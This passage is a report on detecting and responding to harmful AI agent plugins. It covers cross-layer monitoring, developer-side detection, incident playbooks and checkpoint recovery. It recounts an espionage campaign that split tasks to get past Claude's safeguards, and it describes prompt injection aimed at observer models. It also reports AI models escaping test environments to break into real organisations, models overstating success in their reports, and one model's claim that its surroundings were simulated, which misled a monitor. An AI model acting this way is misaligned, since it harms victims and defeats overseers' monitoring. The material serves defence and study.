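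Part of the gain may come from how little some detectors could see of the application record. XGBoost and three other detectors received only counts from it, such as the number of tool calls, and Zavrak found that detectors do much better when they can use the meaning of the text. But six of the detectors were language models that read a text version of the records, and they also did better on unfamiliar attacks with both records than with the application record alone. The kernel record therefore seems to add information that detectors wouldn't get from a better reading of the conversation.

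How King and colleagues labelled the sessions may also make the results look better than they should. They counted a session as an attack only if its effect showed up in at least one of the two records, so the test leaves out attacks with no visible effect in either.

Recording system calls doesn't help much without a detector suited to agents. Falco, a widely used free monitor for Linux servers, scored 0.57 with its standard rules, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also learn patterns specific to one agent program. When King and colleagues switched to a different agent and model, one detector's score fell to 0.662, mainly because it had relied on a count of temporary files that the first program always created.

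A smaller experiment suggests that linking the records matters, as well as having more of them. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, which joins agents' messages with process, file and network events and asks a language model to judge the resulting chains. In ten attack scenarios, AScope identified the agents, programs and files involved with an F1 score of 85.3%. F1 is a kind of average of recall and precision that is low if either is low. The same language model scored 21.9% when given the raw logs without the links. Each scenario had about 2,000 log entries, and a model can easily lose track of a few related ones among so many.

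AScope did less well at rebuilding whole attacks, recovering 13 of 23 attack paths with an F1 of 66.7%. The team that built AScope also wrote the ten scenarios used to test it. All ten contained attacks, so the results don't measure how often AScope would raise an alert about a harmless session.

In a separate test where AScope had only application records, Cai and colleagues found that it flagged 22.7% of the sessions in which no attack had succeeded. They suggest that operating-system records would help to separate failed attacks from successful ones. That may be true, but another detector with the same recall and the same records flagged only 9.8% of these sessions, so the missing records can't fully explain AScope's false alarms.

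### What a second stream does to false alerts

King and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for the joined records, so we have to estimate how joining them would change the number of alerts. In the earlier example, a company had 100,000 sessions and 10 attacks, and a detector on tool calls raised about 9 true and 7,100 false alerts. We assume the company adds a second detector that reads operating-system events and has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

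If the company investigates only sessions that both detectors flag, and their errors are independent, the numbers are:

- 9.27 × 80% ≈ 7.4 true alerts
- 7,099 × 1% ≈ 71 false alerts

The precision is 7.4 / (7.4 + 71) ≈ 9.5%, up from 0.13%. At five minutes per alert, review would take about six and a half hours instead of almost 600.

This calculation assumes that the two detectors raise false alarms independently, which may not hold. A developer who asks an agent to install an unfamiliar tool and move a large set of files may trigger both detectors, because this unusual but harmless job produces odd tool calls and odd system calls. In the worst case, the first detector also raises every false alarm that the second one does, so all of the second detector's 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000 false alarms remain.

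| Rule for investigating a session | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector flags it | 9.3 | 7,100 | 0.13% |
| Second detector flags it | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 7.4 | 71 | 9.5% |
| Both flag it, half of the second's false alarms shared | 7.4 | 500 | 1.5% |
| Both flag it, all of the second's false alarms shared | 7.4 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
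| Either flags it, independent errors | 9.9 | 8,000 | 0.12% |

In the worst case, the company would do slightly better with the second detector alone, because the first would remove no false alarms and would still cause the company to miss some real attacks.

A company can measure how much the two detectors' false alarms overlap by running both on sessions it believes are harmless. In 10,000 such sessions, independent errors would produce about 7 joint alerts, while complete overlap would produce about 100. The difference would be visible even if a few of the sessions were attacks.

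Requiring alerts from both detectors could also miss many of the password thefts that the second stream was added to catch, which the table doesn't show. King and colleagues found that the application record reveals little when a plugin secretly copies passwords into a log, so the detector reading that record may not raise an alert. A single detector that reads both records avoids this problem because it can act on strong evidence from one of them. The company could also accept one alert for a few serious events, such as a plugin opening a password file, and require two for everything else.

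### Where joined records fall short

Monitoring a computer's kernel doesn't cover what a plugin does on someone else's server. Wong and Chen note that local records can show that the agent called a remote MCP server, but not what the server then did. This affects a large share of plugins, since Ox Security's figures suggest that publishers host most MCP servers themselves. The agent itself may also run on someone else's computers. Microsoft's example agent runs on Microsoft's own platform, where a customer can't install a tool like AgentSight.

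The customer can still examine the data before it leaves. In the invoice example, the agent sent the summary in its call, so a check on the call's arguments could have blocked it. Microsoft also suggests forwarding the MCP server's own records to the customer's monitoring system, but a malicious publisher could leave the theft out of them.

Even systems that record events accurately often lack a shared identifier. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, explains that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) application and its server produce separate traces by default. MCP's standard trace fields can connect the two, but only if the application fills them in and the server copies the identifier into its own records. Without the identifier, an investigator has to match records by time and text, which is error-prone.

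Some host applications already produce records that can be linked. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can add a session identifier to its records and place the work of any sub-agent (a helper agent that the main one starts) in the same trace. The feature is still in beta, and names in the records may change, which could break a search that joins these records with other logs.

Shared credentials cause a different problem. If five agents use one database account and all were active when that account read the thirty invoices, the database's record could refer to any of them. An agent that uses an employee's login creates the same ambiguity. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, which would also let a company block one agent without locking out the others. Separate identities don't fully solve the problem inside a single computer because a sub-agent may run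 in the same process as its parent, as Wong and Chen point out.

Finally, AgentSight, AgentLoupe and AScope all rely on an observer model, and injected text can mislead it, as it can any model that checks a trace. For example, a malicious web page could include a claim, addressed to the observer, that the security team had approved the upload. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues tested such an attack. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's judgement can also vary with the model and the wording of its prompt.

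Anthropic's Claude Code hides tool responses from the checking model. That precaution is harder to apply here, because the response is often the record that explains why the agent changed course, and even file names and commands can contain an attacker's words. It is safer to have fixed rules raise an alert based on facts that the attacker's words can't change, such as a password file being opened just before an upload to a new address. The observer could then explain the alert to a person but could not cancel it.

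## What can a model's developer see that its customers cannot?

A model's developer holds the prompts and tool calls of many customers, so it can find patterns that no single customer could. But these text records often don't show what a plugin's code did or whether anyone came to harm. Anthropic caught an ongoing spying campaign that used its coding assistant. Yet it took months to notice that its own models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and Google learned of similar break-ins only when an outside tester reported them.

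### Patterns across accounts

In Microsoft's invoice example, a plugin that checks bank details began asking agents to attach a summary of thirty unpaid invoices. Suppose 200 companies use that plugin, each runs 50 agent sessions a day, and one session at each company leaks a summary. Suppose one in 10,000 harmless sessions also looks like a leak.

Each company sees one odd session. If a company runs 50 sessions a day and 1 in 10,000 looks like this by coincidence, its chance of seeing at least one by coincidence is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% a day. But a company that watches for 1,000 equally rare oddities will see about five of them on an average day, so one more won't stand out. A developer whose model all 200 companies use would expect about one such session among the day's 10,000 and find about 200, all involving the same plugin. If the companies were split evenly among four developers,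 each would still find about 50.

None of the malicious plugins described earlier was discovered this way, and some would not have been. For example, postmark-mcp's hidden copies left no sign in the text the model read. But after Koi published its warning, a developer with stored records could have searched them for the plugin's tools and found which customers used it.

### The espionage campaign

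Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code and a set of MCP servers against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers' software split the work into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, so each request looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to its detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic doesn't say which signal raised the alert or how long the attackers had been active by then. The rate of requests may have helped, since at its peak the campaign sent several a second, far more than a person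 could type.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved, and published its report in November.

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the campaign's use of Claude. Claude's reports often overstated its success, sometimes listing stolen passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who believed these reports would have overestimated the damage, so confirming a theft requires evidence from outside the developer's records, such as the victim's logs.

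The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic's report contained no code, network recordings or indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own logs). Without them, a company that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't check whether it had been a target, and outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it notified industry partners, so it may have shared some of these details privately.

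### Harm by the models themselves

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. All three had used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, and a configuration error had left those environments connected to the internet. The incidents involved no malicious plugin, but the developers had the same kind of evidence as in a plugin case: transcripts of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what those tools returned.

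| Developer | When the break-ins happened | Who noticed | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in stored transcripts | 24 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January 2026 | Anthropic, in transcripts its first search had missed | August |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular | Late July |
| Meta | No date published | Irregular | Late July, according to Irregular |
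| OpenAI | 9 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | By 21 July |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, which prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. When Anthropic published on 30 July, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything.

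One incident did leave a visible trace, because Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. PyPI removed the package but probably couldn't tell that it came from a test of an AI model. Anthropic learned of the incident only through its review.

#### Why the transcripts didn't help sooner

Anthropic already had the evidence of the four incidents but had looked at little of it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The incidents involved seven test runs, and a random 1% sample of all runs would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them.

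Even the July review was incomplete. An AI agent searched 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, reports that the search missed a group of transcripts from other runs with access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and is now investigating the incidents. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident, which was by then at least six months old.

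Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken human reviewers about 770,000 hours at five minutes per transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but the scan could still have missed cases. A search that finds all four known cases could have a true recall as low as 47%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, and finding these four is weaker evidence because Anthropic designed the search after seeing them. The scan also had to infer internet access from text, whereas network connection logs would have shown it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked such logs more thoroughly.

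#### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google and Meta depended on Irregular to alert them. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic's message to Irregular on 27 July probably prompted this. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Meta confirmed in August that Irregular had alerted it, and promised a full account once it had the facts.

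Google told the three affected organisations and the US authorities about the incidents, but didn't tell the public until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google's reason was that the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised its mistake. Other developers may have made the same judgement about incidents that no journalist has asked about, so the true number of incidents may be higher than the public count.

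OpenAI's case went differently because the victim noticed the attack. Fortune (2026) dates it to 9–13 July, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI publicly identified its models five days later, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI had the records needed to explain why its models had done what Hugging Face recorded on its servers.

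OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 12 days before the attack began. Staff traced the alert to the agents but let the test continue. About a month before that, another team had seen agents use the internet without permission. The alert worked but people misjudged it, so more monitoring would not have fixed this. Anthropic describes a similar problem in its training, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flawed exercises that its automated monitors had flagged.

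### Would the developer's monitors have caught these cases?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had found in July. It normally leaves two of these monitors off in hacking tests because they would flag too much.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
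| Claude Code's auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| Review after the fact | Missed it (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught it (about 50% flagged) | Caught it |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably to instructions that described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, though, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript.

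The after-the-fact review missed Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. This supports the design of auto mode, which hides the agent's explanations from the checking model.

Removing the reasoning would have had the opposite effect on the internal research model. The monitor caught that case only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The tool calls and their results raised no flag, perhaps because, as Anthropic suggests, the transcript without the reasoning didn't make clear that any harm had occurred. It therefore seems safer to check each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raises an alarm, although this costs more and produces more false alerts.

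Anthropic made a mistake similar to its monitor's. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, a claim it based mainly on Claude's reasoning. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In those reruns, making the situation look more realistic barely changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unmistakable.

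Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a classifier that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. But the company built it with these incidents in mind, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would catch a new kind of failure.

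Outside testers that use models with reduced safeguards must now monitor them continuously too, including their network activity. This would fill the gap in the transcripts if the testers record connections independently of what the model writes.

### What developers give customers

Customers can't search other companies' traffic, but a model's developer can pass on what it finds in its own searches. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced systems that do this while leaving the customer in control of the stored text.

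| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds |
| What the customer receives | Alerts, for its own staff to review | Full alerts |
| What the developer's staff see | No human review required | The category and severity of an alert, but no content |
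| Planned release | In phases from autumn 2026 | From September 2026 |

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the system will cover Claude Code and the company's other business products. It will also work for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the text will be stored in their account at that cloud provider. These controls apply only to Claude, so a company that uses Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot still depends on Google's or Microsoft's logs.

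Neither announcement mentions plugins, but the stored text should include both the model's tool calls, which are part of its output, and the plugin's responses, which the model receives in later prompts. It won't include what the plugin's code did on the user's computer or on the publisher's server.

The alerts are also narrower than an audit log. Anthropic's system checks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. A plugin that quietly copies invoices might not trigger an alert. To investigate such a plugin, a customer would need to search the stored text or use other records, such as those that Claude Code can export or Microsoft's audit log for Copilot. Pistachio and Datadog found gaps in Microsoft's log, which is a reason to test it before relying on it.

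How long records are kept matters as much as what they contain. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A limit that short would have erased the transcripts of Anthropic's April incident about two months before anyone looked for them, and those of the January incident even earlier. Customers who store the text themselves can presumably keep it longer. The retention period for logs on a vendor's systems depends on the product and the contract, so customers need to check it before an incident and export the records if it is too short.

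### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies, with some exceptions. Anthropic, for example, may store text where the law requires it or to combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But if a researcher reveals a malicious plugin a week after a customer used it, the developer will usually have no text from that customer to search.

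Checking each exchange as it happens doesn't fully make up for this. In the espionage campaign, the tasks looked harmless unless they were viewed together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives other examples of behaviour these checks can miss, including an attacker who coordinates several accounts and an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

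Anthropic responded in June by applying the 30-day retention rule even to customers with zero-retention contracts, and to those who reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept, and Anthropic now offers eligible ones zero retention on the same models until the new safeguards are ready. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models.

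These customers have good reason to object, because a developer's store of text from thousands of companies is a much larger target for attackers than any one company's log. Storing the text with each customer avoids that concentration and still allows automated checks across a customer's sessions. But it may make it harder to compare customers with each other, which is how the malicious plugin in the example of the 200 companies would be detected. Neither company explains whether its system can make these comparisons.

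Keeping the developer's staff away from the text also has drawbacks. OpenAI may have to decide whether to restrict a customer based only on an alert's category and severity. Many alerts could be false, and a customer disputing one may have to hand over the confidential text it was trying to protect. Anthropic's plan to send alerts to the customer works well if someone has stolen an employee's login, but it would work badly if the customer were the attacker, as in the espionage case. Anthropic would still need its own ways to detect and block such an account.

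### Models that no developer can watch

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer receives no prompts or tool calls. Hugging Face did this with GLM, a Chinese model, while investigating the attack on its systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). It had first tried leading commercial models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked its analysis of the attack, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports.

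Developers can only catch attackers who use models they host, so their reports can't show how much misuse takes place elsewhere. Mbgsec asked why a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden would use Claude, an American company's model, when it had plenty of Chinese ones to choose from. Perhaps Claude was better at the work, or the group didn't expect Anthropic to notice. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less reason to accept the risk of being watched.

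An organisation that runs an open-weight model for its own staff holds the prompts and tool calls that a developer would otherwise hold. It also has the records from its own computers, and can combine the two without sending confidential text to anyone. But it has to build the monitoring itself, and it can't see whether the same plugin is behaving strangely at other companies.

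## What should an organisation do when a plugin turns out to be harmful?

In most cases the organisation should disconnect the affected computers without switching them off, copy the evidence, and then remove the plugin and revoke its credentials. In two attacks in 2026, revoking the credentials first could trigger further damage. Most published advice on these steps does not include test results. Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new problems.

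### The first hour

Suppose a company learns at 09:00 on a Thursday that an email plugin has been adding a stranger as a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did. The company received the harmful version at 09:00 on Monday. Its inventory lists the plugin on 12 computers, whose agents together send about one email a minute during an eight-hour working day. About 1,440 emails have already leaked, and roughly one more will leak each minute until the company stops the plugin.

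| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | One person takes charge, notes the time and suspends automatic deletion of logs |
| 09:05 | Staff disconnect the 12 computers from the network but leave them running |
| 09:10 | An administrator blocks the stranger's address at the email service |
| 09:15 | Investigators copy conversations, agent memory, settings and the plugin's files |
| 09:35 | Administrators disable the plugin in every host application |
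| 09:45 | Investigators remove any program that watches for revoked credentials, and administrators then revoke the credentials |
| 10:00 | The search for affected sessions begins |
| Friday | Staff check for anything the plugin left behind and rebuild computers where necessary |

The times are invented, and a real company might need longer for each step.

#### Disconnecting and blocking

Disconnecting a computer from the network stops the plugin from sending anything and preserves the evidence, whereas switching it off would erase its working memory. For this reason, Portland State University's *Incident Response* also advises disconnecting computers rather than switching them off after ordinary intrusions.

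The administrator has to block the stranger's domain at the email service. A block at the company firewall wouldn't stop this theft, because the plugin passes each message to the email service, which delivers the hidden copy from its own servers. The security vendor NopalCyber made this point about postmark-mcp, whose copies left mainly through mail channels. Blocking at the email service also covers any computer missing from the inventory. If the service can't block a single recipient, the administrator can pause all sending from the plugin's account, though this also stops legitimate emails.

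#### Evidence against speed

Two guides seem to disagree about what responders should do first. The Coalition for Secure AI tells them to make forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft tells them to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel.

In the example, copying 12 disks might take two hours, during which another 120 emails might leak. Disconnecting the computers first loses little evidence, so Microsoft's order is better here. If the harm had already ended, the organisation could copy the disks first.

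The conflict is harder to avoid when evidence exists only while a session is running. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, warns that once a session ends, most MCP deployments don't keep the text the model was reading. An unsigned checklist from AI Investigations (2026) suggests suspending the agent's process instead of ending it, which keeps that text in the computer's memory. The checklist also advises against asking the agent to explain itself at this stage. A question would add new text to the conversation, and the answer might be wrong.

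Evidence outside the company can disappear too. Koi's researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that they had saved what they needed before the developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package. A company should save its own copy of the plugin before contacting the publisher.

#### Disabling the plugin everywhere

One computer may run Claude Desktop, Cursor and Codex, each with its own list of plugins. Removing a harmful plugin from one list leaves it active in the others. Deleting its files isn't enough either, because many configurations download the latest version again when the agent starts.

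A company that controls plugins centrally can do this faster. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) recommends a company-wide list of approved MCP servers and advises against the setting that lets an agent use every tool a server offers. Removing a plugin from an enforced list would block it for everyone, although a server already running on someone's computer may continue until that person or an administrator stops it.

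#### Why revoking credentials can wait

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the npm account behind keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of caching libraries. Marinho (2026) explains in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that the malicious versions stole credentials and installed a small background program. Every 60 seconds, this program checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the program ran a command the attacker had chosen.

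Marinho points out that responders can't know what that command will do, because the attacker can change it remotely. In a similar attack in May, the command deleted the user's home folder, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. A disconnected computer gets no reply from GitHub, so the program does nothing. Marinho therefore recommends isolating the computer, saving evidence, removing the malicious files and only then revoking credentials. Saving evidence is urgent because the program deletes itself after 24 hours.

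AI Investigations recommends nearly the opposite, which is to revoke access at the service as the first technical step. This suits cases where an agent is misusing its own access and there is no malicious code on the computer. It also suits remote plugins, because the publisher may hold the company's access token on its own server. Disconnecting staff computers wouldn't stop the publisher from using that token.

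Waiting is also risky, since a thief who already has a credential can use it from another computer. By Marinho's own account, revoking a credential can't set off the trap on a disconnected computer. A company could therefore revoke its most powerful credentials as soon as it has isolated every affected computer, and keep those computers disconnected until it has cleaned or rebuilt them. The trap could still go off on an affected computer that the company didn't know about and so didn't isolate.

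A different malicious program could react to losing its connection. But laptops lose their connections frequently, so the reaction would often be triggered by accident.

The email company has to replace more than the plugin's own key. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) tells users to replace any credentials they ever sent through the plugin, which would include a password in a copied email. If the plugin ran on staff computers, it could also have read keys stored there. The company also has to cancel each old key, because issuing a new one doesn't help if the old one still works.

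### The next day

#### Finding every affected session

*Reconstructing AI activity in investigations* (Microsoft, 2026) introduces a playbook for the company's own AI products. Investigators first establish who used the system, when and through which services. They then work out what data the system accessed before interpreting individual alerts.

In the example, the search starts with every session since Monday 09:00 in which the plugin was enabled. This includes sessions in which the agent never called the plugin, because the model still read its tool description. If nobody has checked the plugin's earlier versions, the search should go back to the day the company first installed it.

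The email service's log gives an independent count. Suppose it shows 1,600 hidden copies, but the records from the 12 computers account for only 1,445. The other 155 probably came from a computer missing from the inventory or from sessions that nobody recorded, so the search isn't finished.

The email log shows which messages the stranger received, but not whether the plugin also influenced what the agent did with other tools. Practical DevSecOps advises counting everything the agent could have reached, and gives the example of an agent that reads 200 documents and sends 15 emails in three minutes. If the company stored the content of tool calls, it can narrow the count to what the agent actually read and sent.

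#### Checking for leftovers

Uninstalling the plugin doesn't undo changes it made elsewhere. The agent's memory is one place to check. For example, the plugin might have returned text telling the agent to remember to send every email to an "archive" address that an attacker controls. The agent could then keep sending emails to the attacker through the company's legitimate email tool after the plugin is removed.

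In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for poisoned memory, responders suspend access to the suspicious entries, compare them with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel those that prove malicious. Responders also reset the agent if the entries have affected how it plans. The same framework lists resetting memory as a quick containment step, but doing this before copying the memory would destroy the planted instruction and any clue to where it came from.

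Configuration files can restart an attack. In the keyv case, the attacker added start-up commands to the project's settings for Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. These ran when someone opened the project folder, even if they installed nothing. Marinho notes that this could infect the computer of a security engineer who had downloaded the project to investigate it. Investigators should therefore examine a suspicious plugin on an isolated machine.

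Background services and scheduled jobs need the same check. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) describes the self-spreading program that infected several MCP servers and many ordinary packages in the May attack. The program added itself to Claude Code, VS Code and the operating system's services, so it survived a restart. These entries can look harmless. The one in the keyv attack had the description "GitHub Token Validity Monitor".

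Marinho recommends rebuilding any computer that ran the malicious code, because a list of what the code is known to leave behind may be incomplete. That is sensible for a large, disguised program. If the harmful code was one readable line, as in postmark-mcp, a company might reasonably clean the computers instead. It would first have to confirm that the installed files, including supporting packages, match the ones its investigators read.

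### How the published guidance fits, and where it is untested

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the response into five phases. Microsoft describes three stages for repairing the harm, and these overlap with the Coalition's middle phases.

| Coalition for Secure AI | Microsoft | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | | Keep an inventory and decide who may shut systems off |
| Detection and analysis | | Confirm the report and estimate who is affected |
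| Containment | Reduce active harm within the first hour | Disconnect, block, disable and revoke |
| | Widen the search and the protections over the next 24 hours | Find other computers, sessions and leftovers |
| Eradication and recovery | Fix the source, however long it takes | Rebuild, replace the plugin and change how the company approves updates |
| Post-incident activity | | Review the response within one to two weeks of resolving the incident |

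The match isn't exact, because analysis continues through most of the response. But both guides say one person should be in charge. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends deciding in advance who can take a system offline, which could easily save more time at 09:00 than any technical tool.

Neither guide shows how well its advice works against a harmful plugin. The Coalition for Secure AI presents its playbooks as samples and gives no success rates or response times. Microsoft developed its three stages for AI systems that produce harmful text, and says incident response for AI "is not a solved problem". The AI Investigations checklist is at version 0.1.

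Some of Microsoft's advice also needs adjusting for plugins. Microsoft recommends a long period of monitoring after a fix, because a model that behaves well in one test may misbehave in the next. A company can be surer that it has removed a malicious program, since it can check whether the file is gone. Monitoring is still useful after removing a poisoned tool description or memory entry, because it's harder to show that no trace of the instruction remains.

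Microsoft also warns that lists of blocked items are only a temporary measure, because attackers adapt. In the example, the plugin's author could switch to a new address within minutes, so the block at 09:10 gains time for the later steps but can't replace them.

### What the organisation can undo

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from five countries, including the US, released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Its main advice, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains. How much an organisation can reverse depends on what the agent did.

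| Action | What the organisation can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Restore a saved version | Decisions that people made using the wrong version |
| Changed a permission | Change it back | Data that someone read in the meantime |
| Leaked a password | Revoke it | Anything the thief did before then |
| Made a payment | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
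| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient's copy |

The company in the example can't get the 1,440 emails back, but it can make some of them less useful to the stranger by cancelling password-reset links and changing any passwords they contain.

An organisation can make some actions reversible for a short time. If the email service holds an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, staff can cancel a wrong one. The delay helps with mistakes that someone notices quickly, but it wouldn't have helped against a hidden recipient that nobody noticed for three days.

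### When restoring an agent goes wrong

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a failure. Restoring a checkpoint may not be enough to recover from a harmful plugin, because a checkpoint rarely covers everything the agent's work depends on. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies five ways in which a correctly restored checkpoint can still be unsafe.

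| Failure | What happens | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs, such as the files it was working on | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | The restored parts come from different moments, so a passed test may accompany a file that nobody tested | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | The agent relies on a fact that is no longer true, such as an old list of employees | 11.4% |
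| Different replay | The agent repeats a step with a different result, but an approval for the original result still applies | 67.7% |
| Forgotten outside effect | The agent has no record of something it did, such as a payment, and may do it again | 2.3% |

The percentages come from 347 benchmark tasks, each run on five agent systems (1,735 runs in total). Wu and colleagues restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. They counted a failure if the affected information could change the task's outcome, so the percentages measure how often recovery creates a hazard, not how often it leads to an attack. However, they sampled 30 of these failures and turned all of them into working attacks by giving the agent a malicious skill. A harmful plugin could therefore exploit the recovery process as well as the original task.

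The outcome depends heavily on what a checkpoint includes. E2B, which saves an isolated machine's files and memory together, had neither of the first two failures. It still had some of the others, because a snapshot of the agent's machine cannot restore someone else's database or recall an email.

Forgotten outside effects were rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks had any. To study them, Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and made each one fail between the outside action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96. When it recorded the action first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could have a record of something it had never done. Failures at exactly that moment may be rare in practice, but changing the order can't prevent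 the problem.

One remedy is to give each action a unique number that the outside service checks, so that it doesn't process the same payment twice. Wu and colleagues also suggest a permanent record of outside actions that survives the restoration.

The natural choice for the email company is a checkpoint from before Monday. The restored agent might then resend emails it had already sent on Monday or Tuesday, so someone should compare its unfinished tasks with the email service's log. The checkpoint might also contain old approvals, including a standing permission for the plugin if the company installed an earlier version before Monday. It is safer to cancel those approvals and ask for new ones. If the harmful content entered the agent's memory earlier than the company thinks, restoring the checkpoint would bring it back.

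### Building the response into the agent

People can't respond within seconds, but software can. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that makes the agent itself detect and repair harm. The name stands for Agent Incident Response and shouldn't be confused with the security company AIR. The system works in four steps:

1. After a tool call, it selects the rules written for that tool.
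2. The agent inspects its surroundings and decides whether the situation described in a rule has occurred, for example that it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.
3. If so, the agent follows the rule's repair instructions, such as deleting the copy and checking for others. It then stops its original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that does household tasks in a simulation, and one that uses a web browser. They counted only tasks in which the agent caused harm, and people judged the results. The totals below add up the paper's separate risk categories.

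| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | New rule prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
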